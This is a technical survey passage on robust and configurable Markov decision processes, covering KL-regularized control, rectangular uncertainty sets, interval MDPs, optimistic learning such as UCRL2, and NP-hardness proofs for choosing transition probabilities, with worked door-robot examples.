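*Well-Posed KL-Regularized Control via Wasserstein and Kalman-Wasserstein KL Divergences* (Stein, Datar and Ay, 2026) replaces KL with two related divergences that take distance into account. Under the first, the penalty for the same shift is m²/2, or 0.125, regardless of the noise. The second adds a constant to σ², so its penalty also stays finite as the noise disappears.

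The experiments compared the three prices on a point mass pushed by a force and on Cartpole. As the noise shrank, the controllers with the KL price corrected errors ever more weakly and let the system swing widely, while those with the other two prices kept it steady. All the controllers came from linear models with quadratic costs, for which standard methods already find the optimum. The results therefore support the new prices in that setting but don't show how they would work in reinforcement learning more generally.

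### Controlling the weather

Free choice of u is hard to justify for most physical systems. If the two equally likely next states are a dry road and a wet one, the formula's solution is for the driver to make rain unlikely, at a KL cost of 0.603. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, raise this objection with the example of a car climbing a hill in wind and rain. In 2009, Todorov had already called it a significant limitation that the control and the noise must be able to cause the same transitions.

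Bušić and Meyn divide the state into a part the controller can influence and a part that nature moves with fixed probabilities. The controller averages the value of each option over what nature may do, then tilts only the probabilities of its own part by the exponential of that average. The problem is no longer linear, so they start with the reward weighted at zero, where doing nothing is best, and solve a differential equation that tracks the solution as the weight increases. This took less than an hour on a laptop for a path-finding problem with more than 1,000 states, and gave solutions for a whole range of weights.

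Another option is to have a low-level controller carry out the transitions that an upper-level one specifies. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, a 2022 survey of such methods, notes that a low-level controller may be available for this. *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (2026) explains that if the available policies can't produce the ideal behaviour, the best of them is the one whose distribution over whole runs has the smallest KL divergence from the ideal one.

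### Reusing a solution for new goals

Recent work in reinforcement learning uses the linear equation to avoid planning again when the goals change. If only the costs at the terminal states change, the equations for the other states keep the same coefficients. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) studies the default representation, a matrix that stores the solution in a reusable form. Each entry is a sum over the paths from one state to another, with each path weighted by its probability under the passive dynamics and by the exponential of its reward. The paper shows how to learn this matrix from observed steps and extends it to rewards that depend on actions. *Default Representation Objective via Graph Optimization*, or *DROGO* (2026), works with the logarithm of the matrix's main eigenvector, because the eigenvector itself gives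 a learning signal close to zero almost everywhere.

Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, keep only the entries needed for reaching terminal states. Their matrix M has one row for each ordinary state and one column for each terminal state, and the desirabilities are

z = M y,

where y lists the desirabilities of the terminal states. Suppose a robot can finish at either of two exits, and its row of M is (0.2, 0.1). If the first exit costs nothing and the second costs 1, then z = 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.237, and the expected cost is 1.44. If the two costs are swapped, the same row gives 1.75 without any new planning. With 1,000 ordinary states and five exits, M has 5,000 entries, compared with about a million in the full default representation. A change in the costs along the way would require a new M.

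Esterhuysen and Jonsson also state the assumption about free choice explicitly: for every reweighting of the passive dynamics, some policy produces exactly those transition probabilities. This is true when every action is deterministic, because the agent can then reproduce any such distribution by choosing actions at random. If actions have uncertain outcomes, there may be no such policy.

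## Planning for the worst or the best transition model in a set

In a robust MDP, nobody changes the transition probabilities. The agent only reasons as if nature picks the worst model in the uncertainty set. For example, the robot's assumptions about a door's unknown opening don't change the door.

### From inequalities to observed data

Satia and Lave posed the problem in 1973, and White and Eldeib returned to it in 1994. Both papers represented the uncertainty as linear inequalities on the transition probabilities. In *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), Iyengar objects that this work gave no method for choosing the inequalities, and that the resulting problems were at least an order of magnitude harder to solve than ordinary MDPs.

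Iyengar's paper reached a journal in 2005, as did *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* by Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). The motive in both is that the best policy for an estimated model can do badly if the estimate is slightly wrong. Both papers therefore derive the uncertainty set from the data behind the estimate. Suppose a planner has seen the outcome of an action n times, and p̂ lists the observed frequencies. One of their sets contains every distribution p with

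KL(p‖p̂) ≤ c/(2n).

The constant c comes from the chi-squared distribution and depends on the number of possible outcomes and on how confident the planner wants to be. For two outcomes and 95 per cent confidence, c is 3.84. If half of the robot's pushes at the door have succeeded, the rule gives these ranges:

| Pushes observed | Range for θ | Worst value of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 to 0.80 | −3.57 |
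| 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | −2.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 to 0.53 | −1.92 |

Going round is still worth −2.71, so a robot that plans for the worst goes round if it has seen ten pushes and uses the door if it has seen a hundred. If half of the pushes succeeded, it switches to the door at 24 pushes.

### The robust Bellman equation

If nature can choose separately for every state-action pair, the best guaranteed value satisfies

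V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ min_p Σ_s' p(s') V(s') ], for every state s,

where the minimum runs over 𝒫(s,a), the distributions that nature may use for that pair. Iyengar proved this for problems with a fixed number of steps and for discounted problems without an end.

The equation has exactly one solution. If no entry of V changes by more than some amount, no minimum changes by more than that amount either, so repeated substitution still shrinks the largest error by the factor γ in each round. This is true for any uncertainty set. The harder part is to show that the solution V is the best value the agent can guarantee:

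1. Let π* be the policy that takes the maximising action in every state. For every state-action pair, take the distribution that attains the minimum, and combine all of these into one transition model P*. If the set is rectangular, P* belongs to it.
2. Under any model in the set, π* is worth at least V. Replacing the minimising distributions by others can only raise the right-hand side, and repeating the substitution with the new model leads to the value of π* under that model.
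3. Under P*, no policy is worth more than V, because V solves the ordinary Bellman optimality equation for P*. This includes policies that remember the past or act at random.

Step 2 shows that the agent can guarantee V, and step 3 shows that it cannot guarantee more. The argument uses rectangularity only in step 1. Without it, the equation still has a solution, but P* may combine parts of different models that cannot all hold at once, and V may then be lower than what the agent could guarantee.

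The proof also shows that it makes no difference who commits first, since π* and P* are best replies to each other. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this view to agents that will meet disturbances after training, treating the choice of policy and model as a zero-sum game. Grand-Clément shows that when the policy is fixed, nature's problem is an ordinary MDP with the same states, the permitted distributions as actions, and the agent's rewards with the sign reversed.

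Each round of the calculation now contains a minimisation for every state-action pair. For the KL sets, this reduces to a search over one number, the weight on a KL penalty. Minimising with a limit on the KL divergence gives the same result as minimising with a penalty on it, if the weight is set so that the limit is just reached.

In 2003, Nilim and El Ghaoui wrote in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that robustness adds practically no computation. Iyengar measured a larger increase on random problems with ten actions, using an approximation to the KL sets. With 500 states, value iteration took about 4.7 seconds without robustness and between 8.2 and 8.9 seconds with it. With 2,000 states, it took 136 seconds without robustness and 650 seconds with it, nearly five times as long. Both versions needed about 150 rounds, so the extra time came from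 the inner minimisation. Iyengar had not optimised the code and warned against relying on the exact times.

### What "rectangular" means

In a rectangular set of models, the set of distributions for each state can have any shape, such as an interval, a ball around an estimate or a few separate points, as long as nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states.

Suppose two doors in different places have openings θ₁ and θ₂. If each opening can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, regardless of the other, the set of possible pairs (θ₁, θ₂) is rectangular. The set is also rectangular, with only four points, if each door can be either open or shut regardless of the other. It is not rectangular if a shared mechanism keeps θ₁ equal to θ₂. A round set is not rectangular either, because an extreme opening of one door limits the other to values near the middle.

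*Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three uncertain probabilities. Two belong to different actions in one state, and the third belongs to another state. If each varies freely between 0.1 and 0.9, the set is rectangular by state-action pair. If the second must be twice the first, the set is rectangular only by state. If the third must also equal the first, the set is not rectangular at all.

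Grand-Clément's notes prove that the Bellman equation gives the right value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors if and only if the convex hull of the permitted models (the set of all their mixtures) is rectangular. The set of models itself need not be rectangular. Adding a fifth point, with both doors half open, to the four combinations of open and shut doors makes the set non-rectangular, since "half open" cannot then combine with "shut". The Bellman equation still works, because nature minimises an average, and an extreme point is always at least as good for nature as one in the middle.

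The assumption of independence can contradict known facts. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first says whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Rectangularity lets nature use one proportion of blue balls for the first announcement and another for the second. If the planner knows that between 10 and 50 per cent of all the balls are blue, nature can make the chance of a red ball anything from 17 to 64 per cent, although exactly a third of the balls are red.

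### Choosing once or at every step

Uncertainty about the door could mean that it has one fixed opening that nobody has measured, or that a draught moves it between pushes. Iyengar calls the first case static, because nature chooses the transition probabilities once for each state-action pair and keeps them fixed. In the dynamic case, nature chooses them again at every visit.

The two cases give the same result if the agent's policy depends only on the current state. The worst θ for the first push is also the worst for the tenth, so letting θ change between pushes does not make the worst case any worse, and pushing guarantees −3.57 in both cases. Iyengar proves this for every set that is rectangular by state-action pair.

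Iyengar adds that such a policy is not optimal against a static nature, presumably because an agent with a memory could learn which model nature chose. But step 3 of the proof shows that no policy has a value above V against P*, which is a single fixed model, so learning cannot raise the guaranteed value. It can still improve the outcome under the other models in the set. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes the journal version of Iyengar's paper, which sets the static case aside as too hard to compute. This omission does not affect a planner who only wants the best guarantee.

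Memory can raise the guarantee for other kinds of set. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and both states lead back to the start. The agent doesn't know which action is the good one. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory picks each action with equal probability and guarantees 2.37. If nature chooses the good action once, the agent can pick at random the first time, see where it lands, and choose correctly from then on, which guarantees 4.29. If nature can swap the actions between visits, experience doesn't help, so the guarantee stays at 2.37.

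The advantage also disappears if nature may choose a mixture, because it can then make both actions lead to the good state with probability 0.5, leaving nothing to learn. Grand-Clément proves more generally that memory doesn't raise the guarantee if the set is rectangular by state and convex (it contains every mixture of its members).

A multi-environment MDP is a list of complete models, one of which is true throughout. It suits a robot that may be in any of several buildings. Suilen and colleagues explain that one can convert it into a problem with partly hidden states, in which the agent sees its position but not which building it is in.

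### Why the agent may need to randomise

The two-action example also shows that when a set is rectangular only by state, a random policy can guarantee more than a deterministic one. If the agent always takes the first action, nature makes that action bad, and the guaranteed reward is zero. Choosing at random guarantees half of the largest possible reward, because nature cannot make both actions bad. If the set were rectangular by state-action pair, nature could make both bad, and no policy would guarantee any reward.

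Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, analysed these state-wise sets. The maximum in the Bellman equation now runs over the probabilities that the agent gives to its actions, and nature picks one joint response for all the actions in the state:

V(s) = max_π min_P Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s') ].

For convex sets, value iteration with this equation finds the best policy efficiently, but each round requires solving a small game in every state. Researchers first developed separate methods for different measures of distance from the estimated model. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* covers a broad class of these measures in one framework.

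Nature chooses here before it sees which action the agent has drawn, and this order affects how much the agent can guarantee. In a small example by Suilen and colleagues, the agent can guarantee 75 if nature doesn't see the action but only 55 if it does.

The agent rarely has to mix many actions. Grand-Clément shows that it needs at most d + 1 in any state, where d is the number of independent ways in which nature can vary the probabilities there. If a single number is uncertain, two actions suffice. The best mixing probabilities can be irrational. In one example with two states, whole-number rewards and γ = 0.5, the best policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

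The table shows which kinds of policy are enough to achieve the best guarantee when nature chooses the transition model once. It follows Suilen and colleagues, who took the results from Wiesemann and colleagues.

| Nature's choices are independent | Convex set | Set that isn't convex |
|---|---|---|
| for every state-action pair | no memory, no randomness | no memory, no randomness |
| only between states | no memory, perhaps randomness | perhaps memory and randomness |
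| not even between states | perhaps memory and randomness | perhaps memory and randomness |

Randomised policies can be hard to defend in practice. Grand-Clément mentions healthcare, where a doctor would have to explain that a patient's treatment depended partly on a random number. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) therefore reviews conditions under which a deterministic policy is good enough even for sets that are rectangular only by state.

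### Intervals, read two ways

*Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) introduced interval MDPs, under the name "bounded parameter MDPs", with bounds on both rewards and transition probabilities. The bounds can express uncertainty about the probabilities. They can also shrink a large problem by letting a planner merge similar states into one, with intervals wide enough to cover the differences between them.

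A policy in such a model has an interval of possible values in each state. The 2000 journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, gives an algorithm that finds the narrowest interval containing the policy's value under every permitted model. It also adapts value iteration to choose a policy either pessimistically, by maximizing the lower end of the interval, or optimistically, by maximizing the upper end.

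To find the lower end, one has to solve nature's problem for each state-action pair. Suilen and colleagues describe a quick method based on sorting:

1. Sort the possible next states by their current values, lowest first.
2. Give every state its lower bound. Some probability will usually be left over.
3. Raise the first state towards its upper bound, then the second, and so on until nothing is left.

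For the upper end, one sorts the states from highest to lowest and does the same. Suppose an action can lead to three states:

| Value of next state | Permitted probability | Pessimistic choice | Optimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The expected value of the next state is 3 in the pessimistic case and 7.5 in the optimistic one. The algorithm has to sort the states again in each round because their order can change as their values change.

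If the door's opening probability θ can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the pessimistic robot assumes 0.2. Starting from values of zero, its estimate for cell A falls over five rounds to −1, −1.72, −2.24, −2.61 and finally −2.71. In the first four rounds, pushing looks at least as good as going round because the estimates don't yet account for all the failed attempts. In the fifth, the estimate for pushing drops to −2.88, which is worse than the −2.71 for going round, so the robot switches to the long way. If it had kept pushing, the estimate would have settled at −3.57.

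The optimistic robot assumes θ is 0.8, so it expects −1.22 from pushing and goes through the door. If θ is actually 0.2, it gets −3.57, which is 0.86 less than it would have got by going round. If θ is 0.8, the pessimistic robot loses 1.49 by avoiding the door.

Without discounting, a robot that keeps pushing at a locked door would accumulate infinite cost, so planners often require the probability of every possible transition to have a lower bound above zero. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended the interval methods to the problem of reaching a given set of states. PRISM and Storm, two widely used programs for checking probabilistic systems, can solve robust MDPs.

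### Optimism as a belief

The optimistic problem has the same form as a configurable MDP in which changes carry no penalty. With θ between 0.2 and 0.8, both give a value of −1.22. The configurator actually sets the door to 0.8, so the robot will get this value on average. The optimistic robot only assumes that the door is at 0.8, so for it the value is an upper limit that it may never reach.

The mathematics of the two readings is also similar. Iyengar notes that every result for the worst case has a counterpart for the best, with the minimum over models replaced by a maximum, and *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that rectangularity is useful in both cases. The best case is easier in one respect, because the standard linear programming formulation of an ordinary MDP carries over to it, while the same formulation gives a non-convex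 problem for the worst case.

Believing the best would be a poor rule for a robot that runs one errand. It is much more useful for one that runs many and learns from them, because the mistakes produce data. UCRL2, a learning algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, works in this way:

1. For each state-action pair, estimate the transition probabilities from the data so far. Allow every distribution within a certain distance of the estimate, where the distance shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations.
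2. Find the policy that does best under the most favourable permitted model.
3. Follow it until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, then return to step 1.

The agent earns a lot if the favourable model is close to the truth. Otherwise, it keeps returning to where it has overestimated its prospects, and the new observations correct the overestimate. Suppose the robot initially believes that θ may be as high as 0.8, while the true value is 0.2. By the 95 per cent rule for KL sets, about 70 pushes, a fifth of them successful, would bring the top of the range below 0.299, the threshold below which going round is better. That is about 14 errands at five pushes per errand. UCRL2 would need longer because it uses wider sets.

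A pessimistic robot with the same starting range never pushes. If the true θ is 0.8, it never sees evidence that would correct it, and it loses 1.49 on every errand.

UCRL2 aims for a high average reward per step, without discounting. Jaksch and colleagues proved that, with high probability, its total loss over T steps compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

D S √(A T),

leaving aside a logarithmic factor. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the number of steps the agent needs on average to get from any state to any other, for the hardest pair of states and the quickest policy. Four times as many steps only double this limit, so the average loss per step goes to zero. The result requires D to be finite. A robot that can fall down the stairs and never get up again has no such protection, since optimism may send it there once.

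### Is planning for the worst too cautious?

The usual complaint about robust policies is that they give up too much in likely cases to protect against unlikely ones. In the door example, the robust policy goes round when θ can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. If all values in that range were equally likely, pushing would be worth −1.99 on average, compared with −2.71 for going round.

The robust criterion rules out even a single trial push. If the robot pushed once and went round only if the push failed, it would get −2.95 at θ = 0.2 and −1.49 at θ = 0.8. Compared with going round immediately, this is 0.24 worse in the worst case and 1.22 better in the best, but the robust criterion counts only the worst case.

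Iyengar's experiments suggest that a robust policy can sacrifice less reward than this. Iyengar tested random problems with 100 or 200 states, in which the state changes by itself and the agent decides when to stop and collect a reward. Iyengar estimated each model from a long simulated run and built KL sets around the estimate. At 95 per cent confidence, the robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary one under the estimated model, but more than 2.5 times as much as the ordinary one under the worst model in the set. Iyengar attributes these results to the two policies differing in only a few critical states.

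The second figure compares the policies on worst-case value, which the robust policy maximises, so the robust policy could not have scored lower. The printed formula for the ordinary policy's worst-case value also lets the agent choose its best action again at each step. That would give both policies the same value, so the reported ratio must come from a different calculation. Neither figure measures how the policies would do under the true model, which Iyengar knew but did not use for the comparison.

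One reply to the complaint is to fit the set more closely to the data, as in the table of pushes above. Wiesemann and colleagues use the observed history to build a region that contains all the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, so the guaranteed value holds with at least that probability.

With rectangular sets, however, a guarantee that covers all the probabilities at once requires much wider ranges. If a planner estimates 100 probabilities independently and gives each a 95 per cent range, the chance that all the ranges are correct is only 0.6 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of all of them, the planner needs to be roughly 99.95 per cent sure of each. After ten pushes with five successes, the range for the door would then widen from 0.20–0.80 to about 0.02–0.98.

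A second reply is to exclude combinations of bad transition probabilities that cannot occur together. Suppose a wind that helps the robot on its way out hinders it on its way back, so that an attempt to move succeeds with probability w going out and 1 − w coming back, with w between 0.2 and 0.8. A rectangular set allows a headwind in both directions, so a move out and a move back take 10 attempts on average in the worst case. Under any real wind, the average is at most 6.25. With the same set, an optimistic planner would expect 2.5 attempts, although the average is at least 4 under any real wind. Another restriction lets the transition probabilities differ from the estimated model in only a limited number of states. Grand-Clément lists it under the name "lightning does not strike twice".

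Such links between states usually make the problem much harder to solve. Some linked sets still allow a Bellman equation, including those in which a few underlying factors drive all the probabilities. But *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that this depends on a restriction on the rewards, and that one can then always construct a rectangular set that gives every policy the same worst-case value. These linked sets may describe the uncertainty more naturally, but they don't give a less cautious assessment than a suitable rectangular set.

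A third reply is to stop giving every model in the set equal weight. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses nested sets, each with a level of confidence. Nature picks the worst probability distribution over models that agrees with those levels, rather than the single worst model. Suppose the robot is certain that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and 80 per cent sure that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst distribution then puts a probability of 0.8 on θ = 0.4 and 0.2 on θ = 0.2. Pushing is worth −2.45 on average, and the robot uses the door. If it were only 50 per cent sure of the narrower range, pushing would be worth −2.87 and the robot would go round.

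## Why choosing transition probabilities is computationally hard

Links between the transition probabilities of different states make planning hard, both in robust planning and when an agent chooses the probabilities in its own favour. Standard methods solve an ordinary MDP in polynomial time, but in 2019 Silva and colleagues proved that finding the best transition model is NP-hard, even if changes are free and the agent has only one action.

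### A logic puzzle in ten states

A problem belongs to the class NP if one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, one shows how to rewrite every instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one.

Silva and colleagues start from 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. Their example has four variables and two clauses:

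(x₁ or not x₂ or x₄) and (not x₁ or not x₃ or x₄).

Each of the two clauses has a starting state and one state for each of its three literals. With a goal state and a failure state, there are ten states in total. The only action is to continue. The process begins in the starting state of either clause with equal probability and moves to that clause's first literal. From each of the first two literals, it moves either to the goal or to the next literal. From the third, it moves either to the goal or to the failure state. Once it reaches the goal or the failure state, it stays there. Each step in the failure state has a reward of −1, and all other rewards are 0.

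Every variable x_j has one adjustable number ε_j between 0 and 1. A state for the literal x_j leads to the goal with probability ε_j, and a state for "not x_j" leads there with probability 1 − ε_j.

| Clause | Chance of reaching the goal from each literal | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε₁, then 1 − ε₂, then ε₄ | (1 − ε₁) ε₂ (1 − ε₄) |
| 2 | 1 − ε₁, then 1 − ε₃, then ε₄ | ε₁ ε₃ (1 − ε₄) |

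With γ = 0.9, a process that fails does so after four moves, and this is worth −0.9⁴/0.1 = −6.56 at the start. Averaging over the two clauses gives

J = −3.28 × [ (1 − ε₁) ε₂ (1 − ε₄) + ε₁ ε₃ (1 − ε₄) ].

The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some configuration gives J = 0. Given a satisfying assignment, let ε_j be 1 if x_j is true and 0 if it is false. Every clause contains a true literal, and the state for that literal leads to the goal with certainty, so the process never fails. In the example, x₁ and x₂ can be true and x₃ and x₄ false. The process then reaches the goal from the state for x₁ in the first clause and from the state for "not x₃" in the second.

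Now suppose some configuration has J = 0. The process then never fails, so each clause must contain a state that leads to the goal with certainty. If that state's literal is x_j, then ε_j = 1, and if it is "not x_j", then ε_j = 0. We can therefore set x_j to true if ε_j = 1 and to false otherwise. This assignment is consistent because each variable has only one ε_j for the whole formula, and it makes at least one literal true in every clause.

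There is no policy to find, and calculating J for a given configuration is easy, so the only hard part is choosing the transition probabilities P. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. The 2019 paper omits this condition. Linear and quadratic configuration costs don't make the problem easier, because they include zero cost as a special case.

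This small formula is easy to satisfy because setting x₄ to true makes both clauses true. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, and its clauses may conflict in many ways.

Approximating the best J closely is also hard. If no variable appears twice in a clause, J is linear in each ε_j separately, so some best configuration has every ε_j at 0 or 1. In such a configuration, each unsatisfied clause lowers J by 6.56/m, where m is the number of clauses. The best J is therefore either 0 or at most −6.56/m, so an algorithm that always computed it with an error of less than 3.28/m could solve 3-SAT.

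### One number in several states

The proof works because ε₁ appears in both clauses. Raising it makes the process more likely to reach the goal from x₁ in the first clause and less likely to reach it from "not x₁" in the second. If every literal state had its own number, one could set them all to lead to the goal, and J would be 0 for every formula, even a contradictory one. Silva and colleagues point out that interval MDPs cannot encode the puzzle because they cannot make two states share a probability.

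Call the next-state distribution for one state-action pair a row. If the configurator can choose each row independently and for free, the best values satisfy

V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ max_p Σ_s' p(s') V(s') ],

where the second maximum runs over the rows available for that pair. This is an ordinary MDP in which the agent picks a row together with its action. If each pair has a short list of rows, standard methods solve the problem in polynomial time. Some best solution also uses a single row for each pair, without mixing, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

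Mixtures of whole models, which SPMI searches, behave differently. Imagine a club in which some pairs of members are friends, with one vertex model for each member. Under model i, the process moves from the start to state i. From any state k, model i leads to the goal if members i and k are friends and to failure otherwise. Nobody counts as their own friend, so every single model fails. A mixture with weights θ succeeds with probability

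Σ θ_i θ_k, summed over all ordered pairs of friends (i,k).

The highest value of this sum is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest group of mutual friends (the Motzkin–Straus theorem). If three people are mutual friends, equal weights on their three models succeed with probability 2/3. We can therefore compute ω from the success probability of the best mixture. Computing ω is another NP-hard problem, so finding the best mixture is NP-hard too, even though the list of models is short. If the configurator could choose the rows independently, one pair of friends would be enough to succeed with certainty.

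A one-time penalty for changing transition probabilities can make the problem hard even if the rows are independent. Suppose a robot may start in any of several rooms, each room has passages to some of the doors, and every open door leads to the goal. Opening a door incurs a fixed penalty, small enough that connecting every room to the goal is worthwhile. The best configuration then opens the fewest doors that give every room a passage to an open one. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. The KL penalty avoids this difficulty because it applies at every step, so the Bellman equation can include it.

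*The hardness of minimizing design cost subject to planning problems* (Saberifar, O'Kane and Shell, 2019) uses set cover in a similar way for the choice of a robot's actuators. In its example, a robot must pass four gates in a row. Gate 1 opens for actions 2 and 4, gate 2 for actions 1, 3 and 4, gate 3 for actions 1 and 2, and gate 4 for actions 1 and 3. The design cost is the number of different actions the robot can perform. No single action opens all four gates, so the minimum cost is two, for example with actions 2 and 3. Without a design cost, the problem would be trivial because the designer could install every actuator, whereas the 3-SAT construction is hard even without a cost.

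### The same puzzle with nature as the player

Changing the failure state's reward from −1 to 1 turns the ten states into a robust MDP, in which nature tries to keep the process out of the failure state. The worst-case value is 0 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (Bagnell, Ng and Schneider, 2001) had already used 3-SAT to prove that robust MDPs are NP-hard in general, and its proof inspired the one by Silva and colleagues. Wiesemann and colleagues later showed that the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even if all its numbers are small.

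When there is only one action, the hard part is finding the worst-case transition probabilities for a fixed policy. Grand-Clément finds that this is the main source of difficulty in robust MDPs generally. If a Bellman equation gives the worst-case value of every fixed policy, one can also efficiently compute the best policy that depends only on the current state.

The problem can remain tractable when states are linked. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets*, note that even approximating a policy's worst-case value is NP-hard in general, but they find a polynomial-time method for sets that limit the total deviation from an estimated model. Such a set is not rectangular, because nature has to divide the allowed deviation among all the states. The method uses the fact that each way of dividing it gives a rectangular set. A limit on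 total deviation restricts how much nature can change in each state, whereas a shared parameter also determines how a change in one state affects the others.

### Harder than 3-SAT

Researchers who verify computer systems study the same problem under the name "parameter synthesis". They use parametric MDPs, in which each transition probability is a polynomial in a set of parameters, and ask whether some parameter values make the probability of reaching a target state high or low enough. One reason to let transitions share parameters is that it makes the model more realistic. In an interval model, where transitions don't share parameters, the chance that a coin lands heads could depend on what the person tossing it remembers.

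*The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) classifies these questions using the existential theory of the reals (ETR). An ETR problem is to decide whether some real numbers satisfy a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities. Such problems are NP-hard in general and can be solved with polynomial memory, though perhaps not in polynomial time. An ETR-complete problem is as hard as any problem in this class. In the table, a Markov chain is an MDP with only one action.

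| Model and requirement on the probability | Fixed number of parameters | Any number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain, at least or at most ½ | polynomial time | ETR-complete |
| Markov chain, above or below ½ | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| MDP, at least or at most ½ under some policy | in NP | ETR-complete |
| MDP, above or below ½ under some policy | in NP | NP-hard |
| MDP, any of these under every policy | in NP | ETR-complete |

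The proof turns polynomials into Markov chains. For example, Junges and colleagues rewrite y − 2x²y so that, apart from a constant, every term is a product of probabilities with a positive coefficient:

y − 2x²y + 2 = 2(1−x)xy + 2(1−x)y + 2(1−y) + y.

Dividing by 8 gives coefficients of ¼, ¼, ¼ and ⅛. The chain's first step picks one of four branches with these probabilities, or a dead end with the remaining probability of ⅛. On the first branch, the chain reaches the target only if events with probabilities 1−x, x and y all happen, and the other branches work the same way. The polynomial y − 2x²y can be zero or negative exactly when the chain can reach its target with probability at most ¼. The same method works for any polynomial. The resulting chains have no loops, and their parametric probabilities all have the form x or 1−x.

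The only solution may be irrational. For a probability x, the polynomial (2x² − 1)² is at most zero only at x = 1/√2, so the matching chain meets its requirement only at this value. A 3-SAT solution, by contrast, is a short list of trues and falses. If the requirement is strict, such as "below zero", any solution has fractions close to it that also work. Junges and colleagues have no proof that the strict version for Markov chains is ETR-hard. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a compendium of such problems, lists the non-strict version for chains without loops as ETR-complete and says the result carries over to MDPs.

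These results concern the probability of reaching a target, without discounting. In a chain without loops, adding waiting steps can make all paths the same length. Discounting then multiplies every value by the same factor, so finding the best transition model in a discounted MDP is also ETR-hard if states can share parameters in this way.

Junges and colleagues show that if every parameter must lie strictly between 0 and 1, one can decide in polynomial time whether some setting makes the probability of reaching the target equal to 1. Even with this restriction, deciding whether some setting raises that probability above ½ remains NP-hard.

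For a Markov chain, the problem can be solved in polynomial time even if a single parameter governs thousands of states (middle column). The difficulty comes from having many such parameters.

Shared parameters also arise when an agent can't see the full state. In rock-paper-scissors, a player must choose before seeing the opponent's move, so the probability of playing "paper" is the same in all three hidden states. Junges and colleagues explain that choosing parameters in a Markov chain is equivalent to finding a controller with limited memory for a problem with partly hidden states.

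### Exact gradients and flat regions

P-ITERATION computes its gradient with the policy held fixed. This gradient is exact wherever the current policy stays optimal under small changes to P, because the optimal value and the fixed policy's value are then equal near P and so have the same gradient.

Silva and colleagues also derived a method that accounts for changes in the policy by differentiating the conditions that an optimal solution must satisfy. The method solves a linear system with one equation for each state and one for each state-action pair. A corridor with 100 cells and five actions therefore needs 600 equations, compared with 100 when the policy is fixed. Where the fixed-policy gradient is exact, the larger system gives the same result but takes more computation.

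The exception is a point where two policies are equally good and a small change to the configuration makes one better than the other. For the robot's door, this happens at θ ≈ 0.299. The slope of the optimal value is 0 just below this point and about 6.6 just above it, and the fixed-policy formula gives either slope, depending on which policy the planner found. Such points make up a negligible share of all configurations, so a random start almost never lands on one.

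Flat regions, such as the one below 0.299, are a more serious problem. The gradient there is correctly zero, so computing it more accurately wouldn't help find the improvement further on.

The flat region can grow when several changes are useful only together. Suppose the grid has an extra row, so that two doors, one behind the other, separate the robot from the goal. The way round takes four moves and is worth −3.44, while the direct way takes two moves and is worth −1.9 if both doors are open. Opening only one door, however wide, gains nothing. If both openings start at random values between 0 and 1, the robot still goes round in about 60 per cent of cases, and in those cases the gradient is zero for both doors.

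### Ten numbers or a thousand models

Silva and colleagues call a parameterisation local if its parameters set particular transition probabilities, as the door's θ does. A global parameterisation mixes complete transition models. In the racing problem of Metelli and colleagues, the car has two aerodynamic settings and two engine settings, so there are four complete models to mix. The number doubles with every further two-way feature:

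| Two-way features | Local parameters | Complete models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 25 | 25 | 33.6 million |
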